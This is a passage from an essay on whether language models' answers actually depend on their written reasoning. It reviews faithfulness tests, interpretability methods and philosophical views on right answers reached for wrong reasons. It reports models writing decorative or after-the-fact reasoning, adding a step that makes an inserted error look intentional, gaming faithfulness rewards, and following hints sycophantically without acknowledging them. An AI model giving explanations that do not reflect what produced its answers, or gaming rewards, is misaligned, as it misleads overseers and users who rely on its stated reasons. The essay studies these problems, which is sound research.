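A model that handles the negation and the paraphrase correctly responds to what the record means, not just to a word in it. Replacing the ulcer with a blood thinner is more informative, because the two have little in common except that both raise the risk of bleeding. If the model answers "no" for both the ulcer and the blood thinner, and "yes" for a broken wrist, its answers vary with that risk.

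But a longer card that also listed blood thinners would produce the same answers. To rule that out, the overseer could describe an invented painkiller and state in the prompt whether it irritates the stomach. No card covers a drug that doesn't exist, so a model that answers such questions correctly has to work from the stated risk.

Newly written problems similarly guard against memorised answers, because the training data can't contain them. It helps if the new question resembles a familiar one but has a different right answer, as the altered riddles do, since recall then leads to a visible error.

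A model could pass all of these tests and still recall an exam item whenever it gets a typical ulcer record, including the original patient's.

If a model's answers vary from run to run, an overseer has to compare rates. Bürger and colleagues did this with a formula for the smallest share of a model's answers that a fact must have influenced:

R = max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer when the question contains the fact, and p₀ is its probability when the question does not. If the model says "no" 60% of the time with the ulcer in the record and 30% of the time without it, R is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 0.5, so the ulcer influenced at least half of the "no" answers. The share may be higher, because the ulcer may also have influenced answers that the model would have given without it.

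Among correct answers that needed written reasoning on a difficult medical-diagnosis task, this minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical attribute. The written reasoning hardly ever mentioned either influence, though the influence of sex was not necessarily a mistake, since sex can be medically relevant. R describes the whole group of answers, not any one of them.

### What the model would have said

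Suppose the model said "no" yesterday about a patient with an ulcer, and the overseer wants to know whether that particular answer depended on the ulcer. She deletes the ulcer from the record and runs the model again. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) examines what she can learn from such a rerun.

If the model always picks the most probable next word, its output is at least approximately a fixed function of the prompt, so the rerun shows what the model would have output yesterday. If the model picks its words partly at random, the result depends on how we interpret the randomness.

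On the *idealised* interpretation, every word is a truly random draw. Yesterday's draw carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced, so the rerun draws from the right distribution. With the rates above, there is a 30% chance that the model would have said "no" without the ulcer. But the rerun gives only something the model *might* have said. Beckers points out that asking what happens now still differs in meaning from asking what might have happened instead, even though the probabilities are the same.

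On the literal interpretation, a program picks a word using a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but isn't. What the model would have said yesterday then depends on the number generated yesterday.

Suppose the program picks "no" whenever the number is below the probability of "no", which is 0.6 with the ulcer in the record and 0.3 without it. The model said "no", so yesterday's number was below 0.6. Half of the numbers below 0.6 are also below 0.3, so there is a 50% chance that the model would have said "no" without the ulcer in the record.

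If the program instead puts the likelier answer first, "no" still gets the numbers below 0.6 with the ulcer. Without the ulcer, "yes" is likelier and gets the numbers below 0.7, which leaves the rest for "no". No number gives "no" in both cases, so the model would certainly have said "yes" without the ulcer. Both programs produce "no" 60% of the time with the ulcer and 30% of the time without it, so the overseer could not find out which program she has by rerunning the model. She would need yesterday's number and the details of the program, which are not normally recorded.

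Beckers prefers the idealised interpretation. If the program takes its numbers from the clock, then on the literal interpretation the model might have answered differently just because it was Wednesday and not Tuesday, which has nothing to do with the patient. That is a good reason to ignore the numbers when judging how a model generally responds, but ignoring them means accepting that there may be no single answer the model would have given for yesterday's patient. Even if there were one, it would not show what the "no" was based on, since a model with a backup can answer for a reason even when it would have given the same answer without that reason.

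### Changing the written reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, an overseer can cut the text short, alter a step or replace the text entirely, and see whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small random changes to the numbers in the reasoning. The paper calls a step "true-thinking" if the step has a real effect on the answer and "decorative" if it has hardly any.

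Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define two measures. *Causal importance* is about whether the model uses its text. They cut the text off after each token (a word or piece of a word), make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. They then compare each pₖ with p_T, the probability after the full text of T tokens:

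causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and q of a single answer, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures how uncertain an outcome with probability p is. In base 2, JS runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely opposed ones.

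Suppose a text has four parts. In one case, the probability of the final answer is 0.10 after the first part, then 0.15, 0.40 and 0.95 after the later parts. The divergences from 0.95 are about 0.62, 0.54, 0.28 and 0, with a mean of about 0.36, so the model clearly needed the text to reach its answer. In another case, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, and the mean divergence is only about 0.0001, so the answer was practically settled by the end of the first part.

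*Sufficiency* measures whether the text leads a reader to the answer. Yu and colleagues delete every appearance of the answer from the text, then have a second model work out the answer twice, once from the text alone and once from the text and the question. Sufficiency is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't. A reason can score well on this measure even if the model didn't use it. The FIXED-ANSWER version's sentence about the ulcer and the bleeding risk would lead any informed reader to "no", but its causal importance would be close to zero.

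Yu and colleagues used both measures to study training that rewards only correct answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On 18 kinds of puzzle, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model often had its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

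They checked this by training the model to answer the same puzzles without writing out any reasoning first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model did about as well without reasoning, averaging about 5 points better. On the other tasks, it did 18 points better with reasoning.

Two changes to the training helped. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a stronger model's reasoning, without the final answers. With 64 such examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding one of the measures to the reward also generally raised both, and left accuracy about the same.

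A model can still score well on both measures without using the reason it states. Suppose the patient's record contains only "PUD", a doctors' abbreviation for peptic ulcer disease, and the KEYWORD version doesn't react to the abbreviation. Its written reasoning states that ibuprofen can make a damaged stomach bleed, and then that PUD means peptic ulcer disease. The word "ulcer" in this text triggers the "no". Causal importance is high because the model wouldn't have said "no" without the text, and the text is also sufficient, but the sentence about bleeding had no effect on the answer.

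A model does a certain amount of processing for each token, so a longer text gives it more processing before it answers. According to *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found in 2024 that part of the benefit of a chain of thought may come from this extra processing and not from the written steps. Researchers have studied the effect with *filler tokens*, meaningless text that replaces the reasoning.

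If a row of dots helps a model find the answer, cutting the row short can change the answer. The dots would then score high on causal importance even though they contain no reasons. They would fail a test of sufficiency, because nobody can read an answer off them. But a sound derivation would pass that test even if the model used it only as it used the dots, for extra processing.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, come closer to testing whether a model uses the meaning of its steps. They map which steps logically support which later ones, then measure how much the model depends on earlier steps that give no such support. They found only a weak or inconsistent link between this dependence and whether the answer was correct. Their measure wouldn't flag the PUD case, because the step that spells out the abbreviation does support the answer. It also takes the question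 as given, so it can't detect an influence that comes straight from the question, such as the make of the car in the faulty alternator case.

### Putting a mistake in the text

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested what happens when a reasoning step is wrong. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, altered one step in its solution, removed everything after it and had the model continue.

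| Questions | Accuracy with no inserted mistake | Wrong answer after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often a mistake in its text led to a wrong answer. This supports the view that models rely more on written steps when a problem is hard.

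Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to task difficulty, and only 0.8% to whether the mistake was in a number or in words. The kind of mistake may matter more than that, since on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time and mistakes in words at most 24.2% of the time.

If a model gives the right answer after a mistake in its text, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read it carefully enough to catch the mistake. Jia and Mu had a language model sort these cases, but the share it classed as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions. A wrong answer is easier to interpret, since it usually means the model followed the altered step. But a model that reacts to single words in its own text would also follow many such mistakes, so this test does not rule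 out the route in the PUD case.

### Reading and altering internal states

A model processes text in layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers for every token. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

An overseer could run the ibuprofen model on a healthy patient's record and copy in part of its state from a run on a record that mentions an ulcer. If the answer changes from "yes" to "no", that part of the state affects the answer, although it may encode only the presence of the word "ulcer". She could then copy the same part from a run on a record that mentions a blood thinner. If the answer is again "no", that part may represent the risk that the two records share.

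It may also represent the answer itself. By the last layers, a model's next output is usually settled, so copying a late state copies the "no" regardless of what led to it. To rule this out, she could check whether copying the same state also changes the model's reply to a different question, such as how likely the patient is to bleed.

Activation patching tests a place in the model that researchers have already chosen. Circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku, can reveal a whole path from the question to the answer, so it gives more direct evidence about a single answer than any test of the text. But Jia and Mu note that it takes a great deal of work and covers only individual examples. It also captures only part of the computation, so it could miss a deviant route that runs through the rest.

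Reading a model's internal states without altering them can mislead. Jia and Mu trained *probes*, small programs that use these states to predict the model's behaviour. The probes predicted fairly well whether Gemma would follow an inserted mistake, correct it or ignore it. But when the researchers pushed the states in a direction that a probe had found, the behaviour did not change in any systematic way over 11,556 attempts. Pushing in a combination of eight directions changed the behaviour in about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the mistake. The pushes may have been too crude, or the probes may have picked up something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it.

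*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the features a model uses when it answers directly with those it uses when it reasons in writing. In the written-reasoning runs, removing only the features common to both had nearly the same effect as removing every active feature. We would expect this if the model reached its answer in the same way with or without the text, but we might also expect it if the written steps used the same concepts as the direct route. The result therefore doesn't show that the text had no effect on the answer.

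### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's interpretability researchers published in July 2026, introduces a way to read internal states as words. The *Verbalizable Representations* method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a state at one layer affects the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. For layer ℓ, it averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

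J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is any position from t onwards. Applying J_ℓ to a state gives a list of the words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to express, even if it doesn't express them in this reply.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of concepts that a model can report, hold in mind on request and use in reasoning that it doesn't write down. The paper compares this set to the brain activity that people can describe and control, unlike the activity that adjusts their posture. Most of the model's processing took place outside the set. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it did poorly at more complex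 internal reasoning.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't directly trained it on how to behave in that case. Suppressing the concepts it had learned from the training largely undid the improvement. So the concepts a model uses to explain itself can also guide what it does.

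The concepts that the lens shows don't always affect the answer. If "bleeding" appeared in the lens just before the ibuprofen model said "no", the overseer would have some evidence that the model had considered the risk. But the word might also appear in the FIXED-ANSWER version, which is about to write that ibuprofen would raise the risk of a bleed. To tell the two versions apart, she would have to replace the concept and see whether the answer changed. Researchers can do this with the lens by swapping the strengths of two concepts and leaving the rest of the state as it was.

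If "bleeding" did not appear, that wouldn't prove much either. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. A reaction to one keyword may be an automatic process of the kind the lens doesn't show.

### When a test changes the process

A more general objection is that altering part of a process may set off a different process. Kang and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. The model writes out steps such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed a digit in one step and checked whether the result that followed changed to match. On average, it matched only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model just had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered number in only about half the cases and gave the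 original number in the rest.

They then let the model continue freely after a change and labelled 60 of its continuations by hand. In 44 it openly corrected the error, and in 2 it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 8 it reasoned with the error but then gave the right answer anyway. In the other 6 it added a step that made the error look intentional. For example, when a 100 in its working for 252 + 175 was changed to 500, it wrote "252 + 500 - 325". That equals 427, the right answer, but hardly anyone would add the numbers that way without already knowing the answer.

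The rate of 39.3% may be low because the model makes little use of its written steps, or because it uses them until it detects a mistake. To find out which, Kang and colleagues controlled the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much it draws on each earlier token. They recorded attention patterns from undisturbed runs on other sums and forced the model to use those patterns while it processed an altered step.

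The model now gave the result that matched the alteration 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention could adjust. With its attention fixed to patterns from other *altered* runs, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself raise the rate.

For this step, the model normally seems to rely on the number it has written, but to stop relying on it when it looks wrong. The usual test therefore makes the text seem less important than it is. Closing a bridge for a day to find out whether a commuter relies on it would mislead in a similar way if she took another road that day but usually crosses the bridge.

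This evidence comes from one kind of sum, and most other steps showed the effect less clearly. A test could also produce the opposite error, indicating that a model used a route it never uses on its own. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which altering a state that normally plays no part in an answer activated a dormant pathway and changed the output.

Interventions still have some value despite this objection, since fixing the attention was also an intervention. The objection is weakest against changes to the question, because a record without an ulcer is as ordinary as a record with one and contains no mistake for the model to detect. But these changes also reveal the least about what happens between the question and the answer.

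### Training for dependence on the reasoning

Besides testing whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning, developers can reward the model for that dependence. The reward for causal importance was one attempt. But a model can raise its score without changing in the way its developers intended. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *CRoS* when they trained Gemma-3-4B with several such rewards.

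Some of these rewards go up when cutting the text short changes the answer. A model can achieve this by writing so little of use that its answer is almost a guess, and any cut may change it. With two such rewards, including causal importance, 31% to 41% of the model's steps were informative, compared with 52% when it was rewarded only for correct answers. The average text shrank from 1,890 tokens to 350 or fewer.

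Another reward increases when a mistake in a model's text changes its answer. A model can increase this reward by no longer checking its work. The share of texts in which the model corrected itself fell from 18% to 12%. In a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues reported that their reward left accuracy about the same and made the steps more concrete. The accuracy results are compatible. On the kinds of puzzle it had trained on, Gemma got 32.5% right with the causal-importance reward and 34.5% with the ordinary one. On unfamiliar kinds, the figures were 34.2% and 41.8%. The results on the quality of the steps conflict, perhaps because the two studies used different models and tasks.

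CRoS, the reward that Yu, Chen and colleagues propose, keeps every step and changes only the order. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, the score for a text s with two shuffled copies s₁ and s₂ is

F = ℓ(s) − (ℓ(s₁) + ℓ(s₂)) / 2

A high score means the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. With this reward, Gemma got 46.8% of the unfamiliar puzzles right, and its texts were about as long as with the ordinary reward. When a hint changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training and 18.8% with the ordinary reward.

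A model could still earn the reward by a deviant route. Yu, Chen and colleagues calculate F with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so a high score shows only that the order of the steps would matter to that copy. The model in training could recall an answer and then write an orderly argument that would have led the frozen copy to the same answer. The score also undervalues reasons that work in any order. For example, a doctor who won't prescribe ibuprofen because the patient has an ulcer and takes a blood thinner can mention either reason first.

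The reward also had drawbacks. On three sets of questions that test whether a model declines to answer when it should, Gemma declined less often than it had before training. It also became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to go along with a hint. Its sycophancy score was 0.218, compared with 0.106 before training and 0.139 with the ordinary reward. If this score is the share of hints that the model followed, and if the acknowledgement rates apply to the same questions, then it followed about 14% of all hints without acknowledging them, compared with 8% before training and 11% with the ordinary reward, even though it acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed.

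## Whether the route matters when the answer is right

A model's advice to avoid ibuprofen protects a patient with a past ulcer however the model reached it. Plato raises the same point about knowledge in the *Meno* (in a 1924 translation), where Socrates compares two guides to the city of Larissa. One knows the road, while the other has never been there but has a right opinion about which road it is. Both get their followers to Larissa. Meno objects that the first guide will always find the way and the second only sometimes. Socrates answers that a man with a right opinion goes right as long as he holds it. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than right opinion.

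Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which could move, according to legend, and so were worth little unless tied down. A true opinion does as much good as knowledge while it lasts, but it tends to slip away until its holder turns it into knowledge by tying it down with "causal reasoning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a road to Larissa that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveller who knows the road is more likely to keep going than one with only a true opinion, who might lose confidence and turn back.

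Socrates must have meant more than steadiness. The FIXED-ANSWER version of the ibuprofen model refuses every medicine, so its "no" to this patient is perfectly steady, but that answer doesn't depend on anything about the patient.

### The swamping problem

Linda Zagzebski made Plato's question harder with an example about coffee. A good cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from a machine that usually makes bad coffee. If true beliefs are like coffee, a reliable source doesn't improve them either. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

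1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
2. If a belief is already true, its reliable origin doesn't make it more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief that an unreliable process produced.

The second premise assumes that only true belief matters in inquiry. Philosophers call the argument the *swamping problem* because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability.

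J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argued that this reasoning proves too much. If justification is only good for getting the truth, and adds nothing once we have it, then it should also add nothing when we have failed to get it. Every belief is either true or false, so justification would never make any belief better. Dutant (2013), in *In Defence of Swamping*, rejects their objection and denies that knowledge is better than true belief. In his view, it only seems better because people confuse value with *expected* value. Someone who hasn't tasted the coffee should prefer the cup from the reliable machine because it is more likely to be good, but they have no reason to prefer it once both cups have turned out to be good.

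Other philosophers say that a thing's origin can matter for its own sake. People would value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than an exact copy. Similarly, a true belief might be better because the believer's own ability produced it and she deserves credit for it. This may explain why we admire people who work things out, but it gives a patient no reason to prefer one correct "no" to another.

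Goldman and Olsson's reply is more useful here. They accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows. Even if a reliable origin adds nothing to *this* belief, a person who used a reliable method is more likely to form true beliefs later. Olsson says this depends on four facts about normal life: the same kinds of problem recur, the method is still available when they do, people reuse a method that seems to have worked, and methods that have been reliable usually stay reliable.

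In his version of the journey to Larissa, the traveller has to choose the right road at three junctions, and a local guide picks the right one at the first. Suppose each junction has two roads. If the guide was guessing, he has a 1 in 4 chance of also being right at the other two. If he is right 95% of the time, the chance is about 90%. The traveller has the same true belief at the first junction in both cases, but he would want to know which guide he has.

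Jonathan Kvanvig objected with an example of two lists, one of shops that sell chocolate and one of shops that both sell chocolate and are likely to sell it. Someone who just wants chocolate has no reason to prefer the second list. Olsson answered that the example leaves out the future, since a reliable website for finding chocolate will probably help next time too. This seems right, but it means that the value of a good method comes entirely from other occasions, so a good route to the answer adds nothing if the question will never come up again in any form.

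A deployed model meets the first three of Olsson's conditions better than most people do. It answers similar questions all day, it remains available, and its users keep asking as long as its answers look right. Shortcuts are dangerous because a cue that has always predicted the right answer may stop doing so, which would violate the fourth condition.

### Answers that something else can check

In some fields, nobody has to rely on the model. Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a formally written proof follows from earlier ones. A proof that passes is valid whether the model reasoned its way to it or pieced it together from partly memorized examples. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original question, but that doesn't require knowing how the model found the proof.

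Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay, reports a debate about how far this attitude should extend. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that his company is trying to build models that solve important problems and speed up science. He finds it more productive to talk about what they can do than to object that they can only do it for some particular reason. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has criticised claims about AI reasoning, partly agrees. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which relies on complex statistical associations that nobody understands and seems to work.

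The comparison has two limits. First, AlphaFold doesn't give reasons for its predictions, so it can't mislead anyone about how it reached them. Second, "it seems to work" describes how well its past predictions turned out. A biologist who tests a predicted structure in the laboratory can ignore how AlphaFold produced it, but one who relies on an untested prediction is trusting that AlphaFold's associations still hold for the new protein.

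In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. When the magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean or something similar had helped, he replied that the model "is reasoning like a human would" and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. Mathematicians can accept the proof without accepting this claim about the route, because a correct proof doesn't establish how the model found it. Bubeck pointed to the published chain of thought, but OpenAI had published a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model.

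Most checks are weaker than Lean. Suppose a route gives the right answer with probability r, and a check passes every right answer but also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones. An answer that passes the check is then right with probability

r / (r + (1 − r) f)

If one route is right 99% of the time and another 70%, they differ by 29 percentage points when there is no check (f = 1). With a check that catches 95% of wrong answers, the answers that pass are right about 99.95% and 97.9% of the time, so the route matters much less. With a perfect check (f = 0), the route makes no difference to whether an answer that passes is right. This illustrates Dutant's distinction, because the better route has the higher expected value only until we find out whether the answer is right.

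The calculation assumes that the check catches both routes' errors equally well, which is often false. A programmer might test software only on the familiar kinds of input that the model's shortcut was built for. Those tests would miss the shortcut's errors on other kinds of input, just as the overseer's first 200 records did not reveal the KEYWORD version's errors.

### What a bad route costs

When nobody checks a model's answers, users have to trust it. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", including in fields where they can't verify results. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Linzen's requirement is easier to meet because a model can use a reliable method even if it describes a different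 one, as with Haiku's sum.

The ibuprofen versions show how much the route matters. We can add a POINTS version, which uses a reliable method that its explanation doesn't describe. It gives each item in a record points based on how often earlier patients with that item later had a bleed, and answers "no" when the total is high. Its explanation mentions only the ulcer.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. 150 have had an ulcer, another 150 take a blood thinner but have never had an ulcer, and the remaining 700 have no reason to avoid ibuprofen. At first the doctors record only the conditions patients have had. Then the hospital introduces a form that prints "no history of ulcer" in the record of everyone who hasn't had one.

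| Version | Errors with the old records | Errors with the new form |
|---|---|---|
| REASONING | None | None |
| POINTS | None | None |
| KEYWORD | 150 wrong "yes" | 700 wrong "no" |
| FIXED-ANSWER | 700 wrong "no" | 700 wrong "no" |

All four versions give the 150 patients with a past ulcer the right answer throughout, so the bad routes harm only other patients. With the old records, the KEYWORD version dangerously approves ibuprofen for every patient on a blood thinner. The new form happens to put the word "ulcer" in those patients' records too, so KEYWORD correctly refuses them, but it also refuses 700 people who could safely take the drug. Its accuracy drops from 85% to 30%, although neither the model nor any patient's health has changed.

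These patients lose nothing with the POINTS version. It might fail with a new painkiller that no earlier patient had taken, whereas the REASONING version could work from a description of the drug's risks. That loss is real but much smaller, and someone who only needs answers about ibuprofen might never notice it.

### Explanations that people learn from and act on

People also use a model's explanations, and for this purpose a reason the model didn't use to reach its answer does less harm than we might expect. A child who reads Haiku's explanation of its sum learns to carry the 1, which is a good way to add. A student nurse who reads the FIXED-ANSWER version's reply learns the true fact that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people who have had ulcers. According to Greco (2021), in *The value of knowledge*, Pritchard thinks understanding is more valuable than knowledge because only understanding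 is a genuine intellectual achievement. If so, the student nurse can gain something valuable from a reason that had no effect on the model's answer, as long as the reason is sound.

The harm comes when people use the stated reason to work out what would change the answer. Suppose a patient reads that she can't have ibuprofen because of her ulcer, then discovers that the ulcer belongs to another patient with the same name. She has no other risk factors, so she asks the hospital to correct her record and consult the model again. The REASONING version now answers "yes". The FIXED-ANSWER version still answers "no" and cites something else in the record. The KEYWORD version answers "yes" if the clerk deletes the entry, but "no" if he changes it to "no ulcer, wrong patient". In two of the three versions, the explanation misled her about what the decision depended on.

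A mistaken belief about the route can also misdirect research. Scientists who assume that a chain of thought works because of what it states may not look for other kinds of text that would lead to more accurate answers. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Quanta Magazine that "we may be leaving some opportunities unexplored".

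### Kant's shopkeeper

People often care about the motive behind a decision as well as the result. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, uses this case to separate whether an act is right from how much praise the person deserves for it, which she calls the act's *moral worth*. The shopkeeper does the right thing but deserves little praise. She adds that utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, can accept this distinction. John Stuart Mill, for example, wrote that a motive makes no difference to the morality of an act but a great deal to our estimate of the person.

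One explanation is that the profit motive leads to honest dealing only some of the time. Arpaly tests this by imagining a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive lead reliably to right acts. It still seems an accident that the shopkeeper acts well, much as it is an accident that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal ends up reading a great novel. The defect is that his reasons have nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. His act is not lucky in the sense that concerns safety, because in this world he could not easily have gone wrong. Arpaly concludes that people deserve moral praise for a right act only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits (2010) defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*.

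On this view, wanting to do right is neither sufficient nor necessary for deserving praise. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing people is generally acceptable but that killing fellow Jews is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. He wants to do the right thing and does it, but he deserves no praise, because her ethnicity is not what makes it wrong to kill her. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and therefore wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise if he acts because he has come to see Jim as a person, even though he would give the wrong account of his own act.

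*Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes a rival camp, which holds that an act has moral worth only if the person does it *because* it is right. *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (Isserow, 2019) examines this camp's main objection to Arpaly and Markovits, that kind motives lead to right acts only by luck. In a case adapted from Barbara Herman, someone sees an artist struggling to carry her painting outside a museum and helps her, but might have helped an art thief just as readily. Thomas Hurka replied that a sense of duty has the same weakness, since a dutiful person might believe that helping others matters more than respecting property, and so help the thief.

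Paulina Sliwa's solution is to require the person to *know* that the act is right. Isserow finds this too demanding. In her example, John sees a drowning child and thinks it only slightly more likely than not that he has a duty to risk his life. He jumps in and saves her without knowing that he has this duty, and it would be harsh to deny him praise. Isserow requires only that people care about what is morally relevant and have justified beliefs about what they are doing. This still excludes Cara, who wants to do her duty but tosses a coin to find out whether she should give to famine relief.

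Isserow also explains why it seems to matter what people would have done in other circumstances. If a man rescues his poodle from a river, it is irrelevant that he wouldn't have jumped in for a Great Dane. But if he wouldn't have jumped in without an audience, that counts against him, because it is evidence that he did it for the applause. Tests that change a model's question are useful for the same reason, as evidence of what produced the original answer.

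Markovits points out that her own account has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism. She takes this as an objection to utilitarianism, but a convinced utilitarian could equally take it as an objection to her account.

### If a model is not a moral agent

Suppose a landlord asks a model whether he must warn his tenants that their boiler may leak carbon monoxide. It replies that he must, because they could die. But the danger to the tenants had no effect on the answer, which came from an estimate of how likely the landlord was to be sued. Although the advice is right and the stated reason is sound, the model resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because it is good for business.

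*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct. It holds that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. If current models are not moral agents, the advice to the landlord has no moral worth, and would have none even if the danger to the tenants had produced it. The lack of moral worth is therefore no reason to prefer one route to the other, or for the landlord to ignore good advice.

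The worry about reliability remains, because in a country where tenants can't sue, the same model might tell the landlord that he needn't warn anyone. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) replies to this kind of worry that safe and fair behaviour matters most in high-stakes settings, even if a system's "reasons" are mere statistical correlations. It adds that people, too, often make up their reasons after an intuitive judgement. That is a fair point about people, but a system behaves safely only if it also does so in untested situations, so even someone who cares only about behaviour has to care whether the correlations will hold.

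In Arpaly's invisible-hand world, the threat of a lawsuit would always match the danger to tenants, so this worry would disappear. We could still criticise a human adviser's motives, but if the model is not a moral agent, the only thing wrong would be its inaccurate explanation.

Current evidence shows more about whether models can recognise moral reasons than about whether they use them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had leading models write marking guides for moral analyses of particular cases, and these covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in human-written guides. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on a scale of moral development. All of them mostly gave reasons from the two highest stages, 5 and 6, whereas Stage 4 is the most common among adults. Some models gave such reasons for choices that belonged to a lower stage, which suggests that the reasons did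 not produce the choices. When the reasons and the choice match, this test can't show whether one produced the other.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's moral argument, on the assumption that a model merely imitating reasoning should fail to answer the challenges. This would expose a model that can recite an argument but not defend it. But a model that can find a good reason for an answer it already has can probably also find good replies to objections, as a skilled lawyer can for a client she thinks is guilty.

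If models *are* moral agents, Arpaly's view implies that some deserve less credit than their words suggest and others deserve more. A model might tell the landlord to warn his tenants because their lives are in danger, but cite only the law. Like Huckleberry Finn, it would then deserve praise for acting on a reason it did not give.
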